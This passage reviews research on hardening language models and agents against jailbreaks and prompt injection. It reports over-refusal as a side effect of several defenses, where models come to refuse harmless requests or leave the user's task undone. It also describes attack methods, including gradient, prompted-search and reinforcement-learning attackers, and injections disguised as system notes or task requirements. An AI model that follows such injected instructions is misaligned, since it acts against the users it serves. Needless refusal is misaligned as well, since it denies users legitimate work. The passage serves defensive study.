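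This is some of the strongest evidence that gradient attacks can improve robustness to readable prompts if they start from suitable text. But the models also became more likely to refuse harmless requests. On XSTest, Qwen2.5-32B answered 92% of harmless requests when trained with rewritings alone and 47% when trained with MixAT. Llama 3 answered 84% and 40%, respectively. Without a comparison at equal refusal rates, it is unclear how much of the gain comes from better recognition of harmful requests.

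### Varying the harmful behaviour

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment* that training with targeted latent attacks covers a narrow range of replies. Each attack steers the model towards one prewritten harmful answer, so training mostly covers direct compliance. Real jailbreaks may instead lead the model to answer in character, in code or in another language.

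The method searches for many attack directions at once and needs no target answers. It adds each direction to the activations at an early layer and records the average shift at a later layer across a batch of harmful requests. These average shifts form the columns of a matrix C, and the search maximises the nuclear norm of C, the sum of its singular values. This favours shifts that are large, consistent across requests and different from one another. For example, two shifts of length 1 give a nuclear norm of 2 if they are perpendicular but only √2, about 1.41, if they are identical. The model then learns to refuse harmful requests under all the directions and to keep its usual answers to harmless requests.

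The experiments tested the target-free method on Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with seven attacks. The results are average harmfulness scores, not success rates, and lower is better. The table shows one suffix attack and two readable ones. CodeChameleon disguises a request as a coding task with encrypted text. Each cell gives the scores for the undefended model, targeted latent training and the target-free method, in that order.

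| Model | GCG | TAP | CodeChameleon | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 49.9 / 6.9 / 1.3 | 34.3 / 17.7 / 11.6 | 23.3 / 19.9 / 6.3 | 5.6 / 21.5 / 12.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 29.8 / 4.5 / 2.2 | 21.2 / 7.8 / 6.3 | 22.3 / 19.2 / 8.3 | 10.0 / 38.4 / 19.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 63.3 / 9.7 / 3.2 | 65.5 / 19.3 / 11.2 | 25.9 / 22.8 / 8.9 | 1.2 / 4.7 / 4.2% |

Targeted latent training reduced GCG's score by about 85% on all three models but hardly changed CodeChameleon's. DAT and the two other earlier methods also left CodeChameleon's score between about 19 and 22. The target-free method cut that score by well over half and led to fewer refusals of harmless requests than targeted training. Its gains against TAP were smaller, and TAP still had the highest score of the seven attacks on Qwen2.5 and Mistral.

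In an ablation on Qwen2.5, training with the 64 most dissimilar directions worked as well as training with all 512, and both did better than training with a single targeted direction. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that variety matters more than the number of directions. However, the ablation did not test 64 similar directions, so it can't fully separate the effect of variety from that of using more than one direction.

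### Why prompt injection may be different

These methods all train the model to refuse. Refusing fully defends against a jailbreak, but an agent that refuses leaves its legitimate task unfinished. Xhonneux and colleagues trained their models to give the same one-line apology to every harmful request. Yi and colleagues found that targeted latent training raised the refusal rate from 10% to 44.6% on harmless requests that look harmful.

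Suppose an agent that summarises mail obeys an injected instruction in 50 of 100 emails. After training, it stops and apologises on 60 of the emails and still obeys the instruction in half of the other 40. Its attack success rate falls from 50% to 20%, which would be a good result for a jailbreak defence, but the user gets no summary for at least 60 emails.

The jailbreak requests in these experiments are harmful whoever makes them, so a model can learn to refuse certain subjects however the attacker words them. An injected instruction may ask for something harmless, such as forwarding a file or confirming attendance, and is wrong only because the user did not authorise it. Learning to refuse harmful subjects would not help a model recognise such an instruction.

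Prompt injections may be easier to defend against than jailbreaks in one respect, because *SecPO* assumes that untrusted text is labeled. The label gives the model a cue that does not depend on how the injection is worded. A jailbreak has no such label because it comes from the user. Jailbreak results could therefore underestimate or overestimate how much gradient-based training protects against injections.

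## Prompt injection experiments: embedding attacks against text attacks in one recipe

An agent has to ignore an injected instruction and still finish its user's task, so the jailbreak results can't show whether training with embedding attacks helps it. In the closest test, from the SecPO project, Chen and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the same exercises with embedding attacks and with attacks written by a language model. Training with embedding attacks protected the model no better than training with fixed templates, while training with text attacks made it far harder to break. However, the two sets of models were tested differently, so the comparison is less fair than it looks.

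### From StruQ to Meta-SecAlign

SecPO builds on three earlier defences. StruQ, the oldest, puts the trusted instruction and the untrusted data in separately marked parts of the prompt. To simulate injections, it uses a public dataset in which each example has an instruction, usually some data, and an answer. StruQ copies an instruction from one example into the data of another and trains the model to answer as if the copied instruction weren't there. The loss is −log p(y_w | x̃), where x̃ is the input with the injection and y_w is the answer to the real instruction.

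Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, argued that this loss leaves too much unspecified. A language model has so many possible outputs that making one of them more likely barely affects the others, including the reply the attacker wants. They therefore added that reply, y_l, to each training example and switched to Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a standard method for training on pairs of better and worse answers:

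$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid\tilde x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid\tilde x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid\tilde x)}{\pi_0(y_l\mid\tilde x)}\right)$$

Here π_θ is the model in training, π₀ is the same model before training, β is a constant (0.1 in both SecAlign and SecPO), and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The expression in brackets, called the margin, measures how much training has raised the probability of the right answer relative to the wrong one. The loss falls as the margin grows. The pairs don't need to be labelled by hand, because the injected instruction comes from another exercise whose stored answer can serve as y_l.

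SecAlign's training attacks were simple. In 90% of examples the injected instruction just followed the data, and in the rest a fake answer came first to make the real task look finished. Even so, the most successful of three optimised attacks, one of them GCG, worked on 8% of cases against Llama 3 8B trained with SecAlign, compared with 45% for StruQ and 97% for the undefended model. In all 208 test cases, the attack's goal was to make the reply begin with "Hacked". Chen and colleagues left GCG out of training because it took over 30 minutes per example.

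The fixed templates had a side effect that those tests missed. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) found in *Meta-SecAlign* that SecAlign models had learned to ignore the last instruction, because every training injection came at the end of the data. In an agent, the last instruction is often the user's own request. On AgentDojo, Llama 3.3 70B completed 59.8% of ordinary tasks before SecAlign training and 6.2% afterwards, so the trained model's 0% ASR there was poor evidence of security.

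Meta-SecAlign puts about half of the simulated injections at the beginning of the data instead. It also uses answers that the model itself wrote before training, since answers from an older model pull its style in an unrelated direction. Untrusted text goes into a separate message role called "input". With both changes the 70B model completed 84.5% of AgentDojo's tasks, with a static ASR of 1.9%. (It beat the undefended model partly because it stopped repeating tool calls in loops, a problem particular to that version of Llama.)

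### The embedding test

SecPO's embedding experiment keeps Meta-SecAlign's data and DPO loss but strengthens the injections. Each injected instruction stays in plain text, and the attacker adds ten vectors that start as the embeddings of common words such as "the" and "of". For every example, the attacker adjusts these vectors over five or ten gradient steps to make the injection-following reply more likely, and then the trainer updates the model. Unlike CAT's attack, this one adds positions to the input, as a real injection does.

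Chen and colleagues tried three placements for the ten vectors: scattered through the injection, in a block between sentences, and in a block at the end. The table shows the results on Llama 3.1 8B. MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice knowledge test, GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems, and AlpacaEval2 is the share of the model's ordinary answers that a judge prefers to a reference model's.

| Training attack | Static ASR on SEP | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K | AlpacaEval2 |
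|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defensive training | 98.1% | 46.5% | 82.9% | 23.7% |
| Text templates only | 1.8% | 46.7% | 84.4% | 24.0% |
| Scattered vectors, 5 steps | 7.0% | 45.3% | 82.6% | 18.3% |
| Scattered vectors, 10 steps | 4.4% | 40.4% | 79.8% | 17.2% |
| Between sentences, 5 steps | 3.3% | 45.2% | 83.0% | 18.4% |
| Between sentences, 10 steps | 2.2% | 25.9% | 69.7% | 16.9% |
| End of injection, 5 steps | 4.4% | 46.7% | 83.5% | 19.6% |
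| End of injection, 10 steps | 2.2% | 38.9% | 80.4% | 17.0% |

All six versions had a higher ASR than the model trained on templates alone. Doubling the number of steps lowered the ASR at every placement but damaged the model's general abilities. In the worst case, its MMLU-Pro score fell by more than 20 points. Chen and colleagues concluded that embedding attacks were not effective here and used text attacks for the rest of the project.

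The static test is a weak basis for that conclusion. It tries six prewritten templates on each case, and the template-trained model already resisted nearly all of them, so a better defence could hardly improve the score. An adaptive search broke the same model on 89.1% of cases. When Chen and colleagues later trained with text attacks and the same DPO loss, the static ASR was 2.3%, also worse than 1.8%, and AlpacaEval2 fell to 19.4%. By this test alone, training with text attacks would also have looked like a failure, although it cut the adaptive search's success by two thirds. Nobody ran the adaptive attackers against the embedding-trained models, so their robustness to adaptive attacks is unknown.

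The loss of ability is harder to explain away, since the text-trained model scored 46.2% on MMLU-Pro while the two embedding-trained models with comparable static ASRs scored 25.9% and 38.9%. Still, six configurations of one 8-billion-parameter model don't rule out better settings. The test used neither CAT's utility loss nor CAPO's comparison with the original model on the clean prompt. DPO makes that comparison on the injected prompt instead, a choice Chen and colleagues themselves later considered a mistake.

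### Training on attacks written by a language model

For the text attacks, Chen and colleagues adapted PAIR, the search that rewrites an attack using a judge's feedback. One Gemini model writes the injections and another scores the target's replies from 1 to 10. Each training example gets eight parallel searches of 30 rounds, for a total of 240 attempts. The searches start from templates based on tactics such as false authority and urgency. The highest-scoring injection goes into training whether or not it succeeded.

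The search always attacks the current version of the model, so later examples target a model that is already partly hardened. In one published example, the user wants a program that finds prime numbers, and the injected text is disguised as a system note requiring an unrelated word puzzle as a final check. This injection reads like part of the user's task, unlike the templates, which mostly insert a second task.

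Chen and colleagues then tested the models on 1,024 SEP cases with three attackers not used in training. TAP and the genetic search of Nasr and colleagues could each try up to 800 injections per case. PISmith, the RL attacker, was trained afresh against each model and then had ten attempts per case. SEP's official check looks for a particular word in the reply, so it makes errors when, for instance, "cat" appears inside "indicate". Chen and colleagues therefore counted an attack as successful only if three judge models, voting three times each, all agreed that the target had followed the injection. A manual check of 1,024 outputs found no mistakes with this rule and 67 false successes with the official check.

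The next table separates the effect of the attacks from the effect of a new loss, also called SecPO. The larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, was trained on injections saved from the Llama run, without a new search for attacks.

| Test | Undefended | Templates, DPO | PAIR attacks, DPO | PAIR attacks, SecPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B: genetic search, ASR@800 | 100% | 89.1% | 29.2% | 12.3% |
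| Llama 3.1 8B: TAP, ASR@800 | 100% | 84.6% | 31.9% | 12.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B: PISmith, ASR@10 | 98.7% | 95.1% | 23.5% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B: genetic search, ASR@800 | 100% | 93.7% | 60.9% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B: TAP, ASR@800 | 100% | 90.1% | 46.5% | 12.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B: PISmith, ASR@10 | 98.1% | 94.0% | 6.5% | 1.8% |

With the loss held fixed, training on PAIR attacks reduced the genetic search's success on Llama from 89.1% to 29.2% and PISmith's from 95.1% to 23.5%. The PISmith result is better evidence that the robustness carries over to other kinds of attack, because PISmith can settle on strategies that a prompted model might not try, while TAP and the genetic search are search-based attackers like PAIR. Average utility over six ordinary benchmarks stayed within half a point.

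A second comparison, using a different training method, supports the same conclusion. SecOPD, a related defence for models that reason before answering, originally used unoptimised injections. Replacing only those injections with the saved PAIR attacks cut the genetic search's ASR@800 on Qwen from 86.7% to 34.4% and PISmith's ASR@10 from 9.0% to 0.4%. A developer can evidently get much of the benefit from attacks made against another, smaller model.

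### What the new loss adds

DPO discourages the trained model from drifting too far from the original. That is sensible when the original behaves well, but on an injected input the original tends to obey the attacker. Chen and colleagues therefore keep the injected input x̃ for the model in training and give the original model the clean input x:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SecPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid\tilde x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid\tilde x)}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

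An ideal defended model would respond to the injected input x̃ as the original model responds to the clean input x. The original model's behaviour on x is available during training because the trainer made x̃ from x. For any one example, the DPO and SecPO losses push the weights in the same direction but by different amounts. Let Δ be the shift, in log-probability, that the injection causes in the original model's preference towards the attacker's reply. The SecPO margin is the DPO margin minus βΔ, and the update size is proportional to σ(−margin).

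Suppose an injection has a Δ of 40, so βΔ is 4. At the start of training, the DPO margin is 0 and its update has a weight of 0.5, while the SecPO margin is −4 and its weight is 0.98. Once the DPO margin reaches 4, DPO's weight falls to 0.018 and training on that example nearly stops. SecPO's margin is then only 0 and its weight is still 0.5, about 28 times as large. An injection that never influenced the original model has a Δ near zero and gets about the same weight under both losses. SecPO therefore keeps training on the injections that most influenced the original model. In runs without PAIR attacks, DPO lowered the log-probability of the attacker's reply to about −400, and SecPO lowered it to about −700.

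On Llama, adding the new loss to the PAIR attacks cut the genetic search's success rate from 29.2% to 12.3% and PISmith's from 23.5% to 7.0%. On Qwen, the loss had a larger effect on the genetic search than the attacks did. The reused attacks cut its success rate from 93.7% to 60.9%, and adding the loss cut it to 13.3%. Attacks made for another model are probably weaker, which would leave more room for the loss to help. These figures show what the loss adds to the attacks, but not how well it would do against the same three attackers with templates alone, so the total improvement can't be divided neatly between the attacks and the loss.

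### Carry-over to gradient attacks, images and agents

Training on text attacks also made models more robust to gradient attacks. Chen and colleagues measured a GCG success rate of 15.4% on Llama 3.1 8B trained with the SecPO loss and templates. Adding PAIR attacks to the training lowered it to 5.8%, although no training example contained a suffix computed from gradients. With PAIR attacks and DPO, it was 8.7%. Not every white-box attack became less effective. The success rate of one that imitates the markers between messages, and requires the model's embedding weights, rose from 6.0% against the template-trained model to 10.6% after the PAIR attacks were added.

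Training on templates alone had already made GCG much less successful. In Chen and colleagues' own tests of Meta-SecAlign, its success rate fell from 87.0% to 20.7% on the 8B model and from 98.1% to 47.1% on the 70B model. Training on text jailbreaks protected much less well against GCG, which still succeeded on 55% of requests after *MIXAT*'s training on persuasive rewritings. The difference may arise because Meta-SecAlign gives untrusted data a separate role, which has no counterpart in a jailbreak.

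These numbers also suggest that a white-box attacker may not be the worst case. GCG succeeded against Meta-SecAlign's 8B model in about a fifth of cases, while PISmith, which receives feedback only on whether its injections worked, succeeded in 95.1% of cases against a model trained with the same recipe. The two tests used different tasks and different numbers of attempts, so the size of the gap means little. Even so, a developer who relied on GCG to find the worst case would have missed most of the attacks that worked. GCG has access to every weight but changes only a short run of tokens after a fixed instruction, while PISmith can rewrite the whole message.

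The SecPO model's robustness also carried over to images, although its defensive training contained only text. Qwen3.6-27B can read images, and the Repeat-After-Me attack writes instructions on top of them, refining the wording over up to 1,600 attempts. The attack succeeded in 77% to 100% of cases against Meta-SecAlign, depending on the goal, and in none against the SecPO model.

The training examples were all single exchanges without tool calls, but the protection extended to agents. Chen and colleagues ran the genetic search on 80 AgentDojo cases, with up to 800 attempts for each. It succeeded in 81.3% of cases against undefended Qwen, 78.8% against Meta-SecAlign and 8.8% against SecPO. SecPO completed 90.7% of ordinary tasks, about as many as the undefended model. With only 80 cases, the 95% confidence interval around 8.8% runs from 3.6% to 17.2%. All of these runs used AgentDojo's option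 of repeating the user's request, which is itself a mild defence. On DTaP, a larger set of 1,838 fixed but strong injections, the ASR was 50.8% for the undefended model, 45.9% for Meta-SecAlign and 7.6% for SecPO.

Most of the attacks that still worked were requests that looked like part of the user's task. In one, a project's README listed extra code as a requirement for the tests to pass, and the agent wrote it along with the repair the user had asked for. The agent finished the user's task in 75 of the 140 successful DTaP attacks, so those users might not have noticed anything wrong.

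### Checking the cost argument

Chen and colleagues say they did not train on gradient-optimised text because it would take too much computing. They estimate that the fastest such attacks take about one GPU-minute per example. For 19,157 examples, that comes to 319 GPU-hours, or about 20 hours on 16 GPUs. Their own run took 18 hours on 16 H200 GPUs, or 288 GPU-hours, so by this estimate the two methods need about the same amount of compute.

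The text-based total also leaves out the compute used by the Gemini models. If every search runs its full 30 rounds, the attacker and the judge together answer roughly nine million requests. The gradient estimate covers only the search, not the model updates, and a one-minute gradient attack may be weaker than the best of 240 rewritings. The argument was much stronger for ordinary GCG, which would need almost 9,600 GPU-hours for the same dataset at the 30 minutes per example that SecAlign's developers reported.

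The computing required is therefore a poor reason to dismiss fast gradient attacks on tokens, and no one has yet trained a model on them within this recipe. Embedding attacks need only five or ten forward and backward passes per example, while PAIR requires the target to write 240 replies of up to 1,536 tokens each. If an embedding attack could be made to work without harming utility, it would save a great deal of computing.

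Some of PAIR's searching may also be unnecessary. With the SecPO loss, it rarely found an effective injection after the 30th of about 75 updates, so most of the later examples contained attacks that the model could already resist. Even so, the longer genetic search later broke 12.3% of cases.

### Matching activations without attacking them

A developer can use access to a model's internals in the training loss and leave the attack as plain text. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, tested this on five reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering. Activation consistency training (ACT) takes a clean prompt x and a version x̃ with an injection, and makes the activations on x̃ match those of the original model on x:

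$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ACT}}=\sum_{\ell}\sum_{t}\big\|h_\theta(\tilde x)[\ell,t]-h_0(x)[\ell,t]\big\|^2$$

Here h[ℓ, t] is the activation at layer ℓ and token t, with h_θ for the model in training and h₀ for the original. The sum covers every layer but only the final tokens that both prompts share. There are usually about six of these, including the markers that close the user's message and open the reply. Like SecPO, ACT trains the model to treat an injected input like a clean one, whereas latent adversarial training perturbs the activations to create an attack. ACT has no inner loop, and its 500 training injections follow SecAlign's fixed templates.

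The comparison method, BCT, trains on the same prompts but works on outputs, teaching the model to reproduce the reasoning and answer that the original model gave to the clean prompt. For the adaptive test, Shah and colleagues trained a small Qwen model with GRPO against each defended model in turn. The attacker wrote eight suffixes per case, and a case counted as broken if any of them made the reply begin with "Hacked". The static figures below are averages over four templates for the same goal, so they are not directly comparable with the adaptive figures, which take the attacker's best of eight tries.

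| Model | RL attacker, undefended | ACT: static, then RL attacker | BCT: static, then RL attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100% | 0.2%, 63.0% | 1.0%, 80.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.3% | 0.7%, 59.3% | 2.5%, 94.4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 90.9% | 34.2%, 49.5% | 17.8%, 42.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 100% | 39.3%, 37.0% | 27.6%, 57.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 100% | 2.0%, 96.3% | 3.1%, 98.1% |

Against the RL attacker, matching activations (ACT) helped more than matching outputs (BCT) on every model except Phi-4-reasoning, most clearly on Qwen3-8B. On Gemma the gap was under two points, and neither method offered real protection, despite attack success rates of 2% and 3% on the static test. On GPT-OSS, BCT did better on the static test, but ACT did better against the RL attacker.

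ACT's lead on GPT-OSS came with weaker task performance. Shah and colleagues also counted the cases in which the model stayed uncompromised and could still complete the user's task on at least one of the eight attempts. This happened in 68.5% of cases with BCT and 39.8% with ACT, which was no better than the undefended model. ACT lowered accuracy on a set of clean classification tasks from 88.8% to 72.1%, while BCT kept it at 86.0%.

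Shah and colleagues also compared ACT with SecAlign on Qwen3-8B. For the same goal, the static ASR was 0.7% with ACT and 56.5% with SecAlign. They warn against reading much into this, because SecAlign was designed for models that don't reason first, and their version was trained on only 500 pairs of complete reasoning traces. Meta-SecAlign reached 1.0% on a smaller Qwen model without reasoning.

ACT did far better against jailbreaks than against prompt injection. After ACT training on Qwen3-8B, an RL attacker with 40 attempts per request broke none of the held-out jailbreak requests, whereas it broke 59.3% of the prompt injection cases in eight attempts. This may be partly because refusing is enough to stop a jailbreak. Shah and colleagues found that adding ACT's average change in activations to the undefended model made it refuse most jailbreaks, and subtracting it from the trained model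 largely removed the defence.

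## Prompt injection experiments: what defenders learn from reinforcement-learning attackers

The SecPO models were trained on attacks from a prompted search, and PISmith, the RL attacker built by Yin and colleagues, was used only to test them. An RL attacker can also supply the training attacks. One that breaks more cases exposes more weaknesses, but in three of four comparisons in *PIPETTE*, by He and colleagues, the more successful of two RL attackers produced the less robust defender.

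### More successful attacks, weaker defenders

The two attackers were PISmith, which gives extra weight to rare successes, and RL-Hammer, which trains against an easy and a hard target together. Each attacked Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B on 560 pairs of user task and injected task from AgentDyn, a benchmark of multi-step shopping, GitHub and daily-life tasks. He and colleagues kept every injection that worked during the attacker's 250 training steps. On Qwen3-4B, PISmith found a working injection for 68.75% of the pairs and RL-Hammer for 33.39%. PISmith collected 7,132 working injections in total, against 4,282 for RL-Hammer. The two were closer on Llama, where PISmith succeeded on 27.32% of the pairs and RL-Hammer on 25.18%.

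They then trained defenders on each collection in two ways. Supervised training teaches the model to take the same actions on the attacked input as it took on the clean input. RL training lets the model choose its own actions and gives it a reward of 1 if it finishes the user's task without carrying out the attacker's, and 0 otherwise.

The test used 40 task pairs from AgentDojo and three attacks absent from training. ChatInject is a static attack that imitates the markers between chat messages. The other two, TAP and the genetic search of Nasr and colleagues, made about 250 attempts per pair. Each cell below gives the worst-case attack success rate (ASR), which is the highest of the three attacks' rates, followed by benign utility. Without defenses, benign utility was 61.9% for Qwen and 40.2% for Llama. The last column is for PIPETTE-Red, the attacker that He and colleagues designed in response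 to these results.

| Defender and training | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE-Red's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, RL | 27.5% / 54.6% | 47.5% / 60.8% | 20.0% / 59.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 15.0% / 49.5% | 12.5% / 53.6% | 2.5% / 58.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, RL | 25.0% / 29.9% | 27.5% / 25.8% | 10.0% / 35.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised | 15.0% / 15.5% | 20.0% / 16.5% | 5.0% / 29.9% |

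PISmith's attacks gave the better defender only in supervised training on Qwen, and by only one of the 40 test pairs (2.5 points). They gave the worse defender in the other three comparisons, by one or two pairs in two of them and by eight under RL on Qwen. If the two defenders' results were independent, a gap of at least eight pairs would arise by chance about one time in ten. The evidence shows that a higher attack success rate doesn't guarantee better training data, but not that it makes the data worse.

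The PISmith-trained Qwen model kept nearly all of its benign utility, while the RL-Hammer-trained one lost seven points. The largest gap in attack success rate may therefore also be partly due to the RL-Hammer-trained model becoming less willing to act in general.

The 40 pairs are not a random sample, because He and colleagues chose pairs on which static attacks had already broken undefended Qwen3-4B. The attack success rates therefore apply to a stress test, not to AgentDojo as a whole. On Llama, TAP and the genetic search had succeeded on only 7.5% and 17.5% of these pairs before any defensive training. So either the 25.0% and 27.5% after RL training come from ChatInject, or training made the model easier for the searches to break.

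### Sorting attacks by strategy

He et al. suspected strategy-level mode collapse, since applying one strategy to more tasks raises an attacker's success rate and enlarges the dataset without showing the defender anything new. Comparing the injections' wording can't test for this collapse, because names and account numbers dominate the comparison, and two injections can use the same strategy with few words in common.

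They therefore had a small language model break each successful injection down into records. A record contains a short name for the strategy, the passage that carries it out, and an explanation of how that passage redirects the agent, written without reference to the particular task. An embedding model turns each explanation into a vector, and these vectors form the columns of a matrix X. Sparse dictionary learning then looks for a smaller set of vectors that can rebuild all of them:

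$$\min_{D,\,\Gamma}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert X-D\Gamma\rVert_F^2+\alpha\,\lVert\Gamma\rVert_{1,1}\qquad\text{with every column of } D \text{ at most 1 in length}$$

D is the dictionary, with 32 columns in the published settings, and Γ holds the amounts of each column needed to rebuild each explanation. The first term measures the error in rebuilding X. The second, weighted by α, penalises large amounts, which pushes most of them to zero, so each explanation uses only a few columns. The limit on length stops the training from shrinking the penalty by making the columns of D longer and the amounts in Γ smaller.

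A language model looks at the records that best rebuild each column and then names the column. In one of the resulting strategies, the attacker pretends that the user's task is finished and then resets the agent's instructions. In another, the attacker presents its goal as an item on the agent's to-do list.

The explainability score measures how well a dictionary accounts for a new injection. The system rebuilds the injection's explanation from the dictionary and takes the five strategies that contribute most. A grader model then divides the attack into components, counts critical ones double, and converts the share those strategies explain into a rating from 1 to 5. The system rescales this rating to between 0 and 1.

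The scale penalizes partial matches heavily. Suppose an injection has two critical components and one minor one, and the dictionary covers one critical component and the minor one. The weighted coverage is 3 out of 5, or 60%, which earns a rating of 2. The grader takes off another point for the missing critical component, and the final score is 0. A dictionary can therefore score low because it lacks one important idea, even if it contains the rest.

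He et al. built a series of dictionaries for each attacker at successive points in training. Each dictionary drew on everything the attacker had found so far, and they scored it on ChatInject's injections. If an attacker kept finding relevant strategies, its scores should have risen steadily. RL-Hammer's scores levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen and 0.35 on Llama, and PISmith's stalled or fell after the second dictionary.

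Strategies are never lost as the collection grows, so lost strategies can't explain a falling score. He and colleagues suggest that repeated strategies came to dominate the rebuilding error, leaving fewer of the 32 columns for rare ones. The score therefore depends on how common each strategy is in the collection, as well as on which strategies it contains. That may suit the purpose, since a defender also sees rare strategies less often. However, nobody has checked the grader's ratings against human judgement, and ChatInject is only one family of attack.

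Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, used a different method and found a similar collapse in the variety of jailbreaks. They trained an attacker against a fixed model and had GPT-4o sort its attacks into 35 known tactics. One tactic accounted for 86.3% of the attacks.

### Paying the attacker for new strategies

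PIPETTE-Red adds a coverage reward to the usual reward for success. If Φ is 1 when an injection works and 0 when it fails, and ES is its explainability score under the current dictionary, the extra reward is

$$r_{\text{cov}}=\Phi\,(1-\mathrm{ES})$$

The attacker gets the most reward for a successful injection that the dictionary can't explain. The factor Φ matters because gibberish would also be hard to explain. Every 25 steps, the system rebuilds the dictionary from its old records and any new ones whose injections scored below 0.5. Keeping the old records stops the attacker from earning the reward again by returning to an earlier strategy.

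GRPO normally gives no training signal when every injection in a group succeeds. PIPETTE-Red still gives one because it also rewards coverage, which favours strategies the dictionary can't explain. It normalises each reward separately and gives coverage half the weight of success. Suppose six injections all succeed, and the dictionary fully explains the strategies of five but can't explain the sixth at all. The sixth has a coverage advantage of about +2.2 and each of the others about −0.45, so the attacker learns to prefer the new strategy. *DACE* (2026) also rewards coverage of strategies. Its system trains a jailbreak attacker and defender in turn, and mixes earlier attacks into the defender's training.

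Even with the coverage reward, PIPETTE-Red broke 70.54% of the training pairs on Qwen and 41.07% on Llama, more than either rival, and its dictionaries scored about 0.60 and 0.77 on ChatInject. Defenders trained on its attacks had the lowest worst-case ASR in all four settings, from 2.5% to 20.0%. Defenders doing nothing can't explain most of that improvement, because they also kept more benign utility than their rivals in every setting except RL on Qwen, where the PISmith-trained model was one point ahead.

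The comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of the coverage reward. PIPETTE-Red attacked 12 task pairs per step with six injections per pair, while RL-Hammer and PISmith attacked four pairs per step with 32 and 16 injections per pair, respectively. Over 250 steps, PIPETTE-Red made 3,000 visits to task pairs and the other two made 1,000 each, a difference that could by itself produce more varied data. PIPETTE-Red also collected the most injections, 8,299 on Qwen and 2,112 on Llama. The number of injections probably doesn't explain the Qwen results, since PISmith collected only 14% fewer and its defenders did far worse. A run with PIPETTE-Red's sampling and no coverage reward would settle the question, but He and colleagues don't report one.

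### Keeping the agent useful

Supervised training gave a lower worst-case ASR than RL on every collection, but it usually reduced utility more. Supervised training on RL-Hammer's attacks cut Llama's benign utility from 40.2% to 15.5%. He and colleagues think the recorded actions are part of the problem, because they show the model one correct path and give it no feedback once it has strayed. RL does give that feedback, but its reward is coarse. An agent that ignores the injection and then stops too early gets 0, the same as one that sends the attacker a file.

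Their defensive method, PIPETTE-Blue, changes the RL training in two ways. The model first learns to check, before each action, whether the latest data contains an attempt to redirect it and whether its planned tool calls serve the user's request. The training then also rewards individual tokens, using the developer's knowledge of exactly which text is the injection. After the agent has written an action, the system computes the probability of each token twice, once with a note telling the model to ignore the quoted injection and once with a note telling it to obey. With H′ for the attacked context, z⁺ and z⁻ for the two notes and y_j for the token, the reward is

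$$r_{\text{tok}}(y_j)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_j\mid H',z^{+},y_{<j})}{\pi_\theta(y_j\mid H',z^{-},y_{<j})}$$

A token with a probability of 30% under the first note and 3% under the second scores log 10, or about 2.3. The system subtracts the batch average, limits the result to between −2 and 2, and adds a tenth of it to the advantage of the whole run, so one token's advantage can shift by at most 0.2. Using two notes in the same format cancels most of the format's effect.

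In an ablation on Qwen3-4B, all versions trained on PIPETTE-Red's attacks. The last two columns show how often the agent finished the user's task.

| Training | ChatInject ASR | Under ChatInject | Without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2% | 31.9% | 61.9% |
| Reward for the whole run only | 3.6% | 45.5% | 59.8% |
| With the two checks | 2.4% | 56.9% | 60.8% |
| With the checks and token rewards | 1.4% | 58.1% | 64.9% |

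The reward for the whole run raised task completion under attack by 13.6 points. The checks added another 11.4 points, and the token rewards added only 1.2. The token rewards also brought benign utility above its original level, although a four-point difference on 97 tasks is only about four tasks.

The complete PIPETTE method also reduced attack success on larger models. Against Qwen3.6-27B, the genetic search succeeded on 70% of the 40 pairs with no defence, 30% with SecOPD and 5% with PIPETTE. On GPT-OSS-20B, PIPETTE reduced the rate from 92.5% to 10%. These tests used a 4-billion-parameter attacker and did not include an RL attacker trained against the finished defence.

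### Training both sides together

PIPETTE attacks a frozen model once and then trains the defender, so it can't find weaknesses that appear only after that training. Co-training instead updates the attacker and defender together. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a co-training method called ARLAS. In ARLAS, an agent carries out web tasks while holding invented personal details, such as a password. The attacker adds text to the page and wins if the agent leaks any of them. It loses if the agent fails at its task without leaking anything, so the attacker isn't rewarded for disruption alone.

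When an agent and an attacker train together, the agent can forget how to resist an earlier strategy as it learns to resist a new one, and the attacker then returns to the earlier strategy. To prevent this cycle, ARLAS trains the agent against attackers drawn at random from all earlier versions, while the attacker trains against only the latest agent. On unseen web tasks, later agents leaked less and finished more tasks than earlier agents did against any given attacker.

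The gain was much smaller on AgentDojo, which ARLAS hadn't used in training. The attack success rate fell from 6.3% to 5.4% for Gemma3 12B and from 1.6% to 1.4% for Qwen3 14B, and task success rose by about one percentage point for each model. The starting attack success rates left little room for improvement. The undefended Gemma model also completed only 24.4% of tasks, so it may have resisted many attacks only because it wasn't capable enough to carry them out.

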